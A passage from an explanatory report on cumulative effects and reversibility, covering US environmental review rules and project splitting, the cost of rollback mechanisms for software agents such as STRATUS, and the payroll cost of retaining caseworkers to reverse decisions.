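From 1978, US environmental regulations required federal agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects, whoever carried them out. The definition of these cumulative effects covered those of "individually minor but collectively significant actions". The White House Council on Environmental Quality removed this definition in 2020, restored it in 2022 and rescinded all its regulations on environmental review in 2025. The statute remains, and individual agencies have their own procedures.

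A developer can try to avoid a full review by splitting one large project into several small ones. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the energy regulator had been wrong to review four connected upgrades to one gas pipeline separately. The company had already put the challenged upgrade into service in November 2013. Courts can catch project splitting, but they may do so only after the steps have become expensive to reverse.

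### What it costs to keep a way back

The overhead of reversibility can be modest for software agents. STRATUS took about 11 times as long on average as a single-attempt version and cost about five times as much to run, but it fixed so many more failures that each successful repair cost only about 20% more. Yu and colleagues report about ten extra model calls per science task with DeepSeek-V3, in runs that averaged 42 steps. These figures exclude the work of writing compensations or repairing effects outside the system.

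Keeping a running total takes the director perhaps a day or two of estimating each month. Legal review can take much longer. Full US environmental impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, though cumulative effects were only one part of them.

Keeping people may be the most expensive method. The payroll for forty caseworkers is £140,000 a month, so keeping ten would cost £420,000 a year, more than the £374,000 needed to reverse everything in December. Only part of this is an extra cost, because the ten would still be deciding claims. Even so, the savings alone might not justify keeping them. The stronger reason is that training a new caseworker takes most of a year, and claimants can't wait that long to be paid. Ten experienced people could handle the most urgent claims while they trained the rest.
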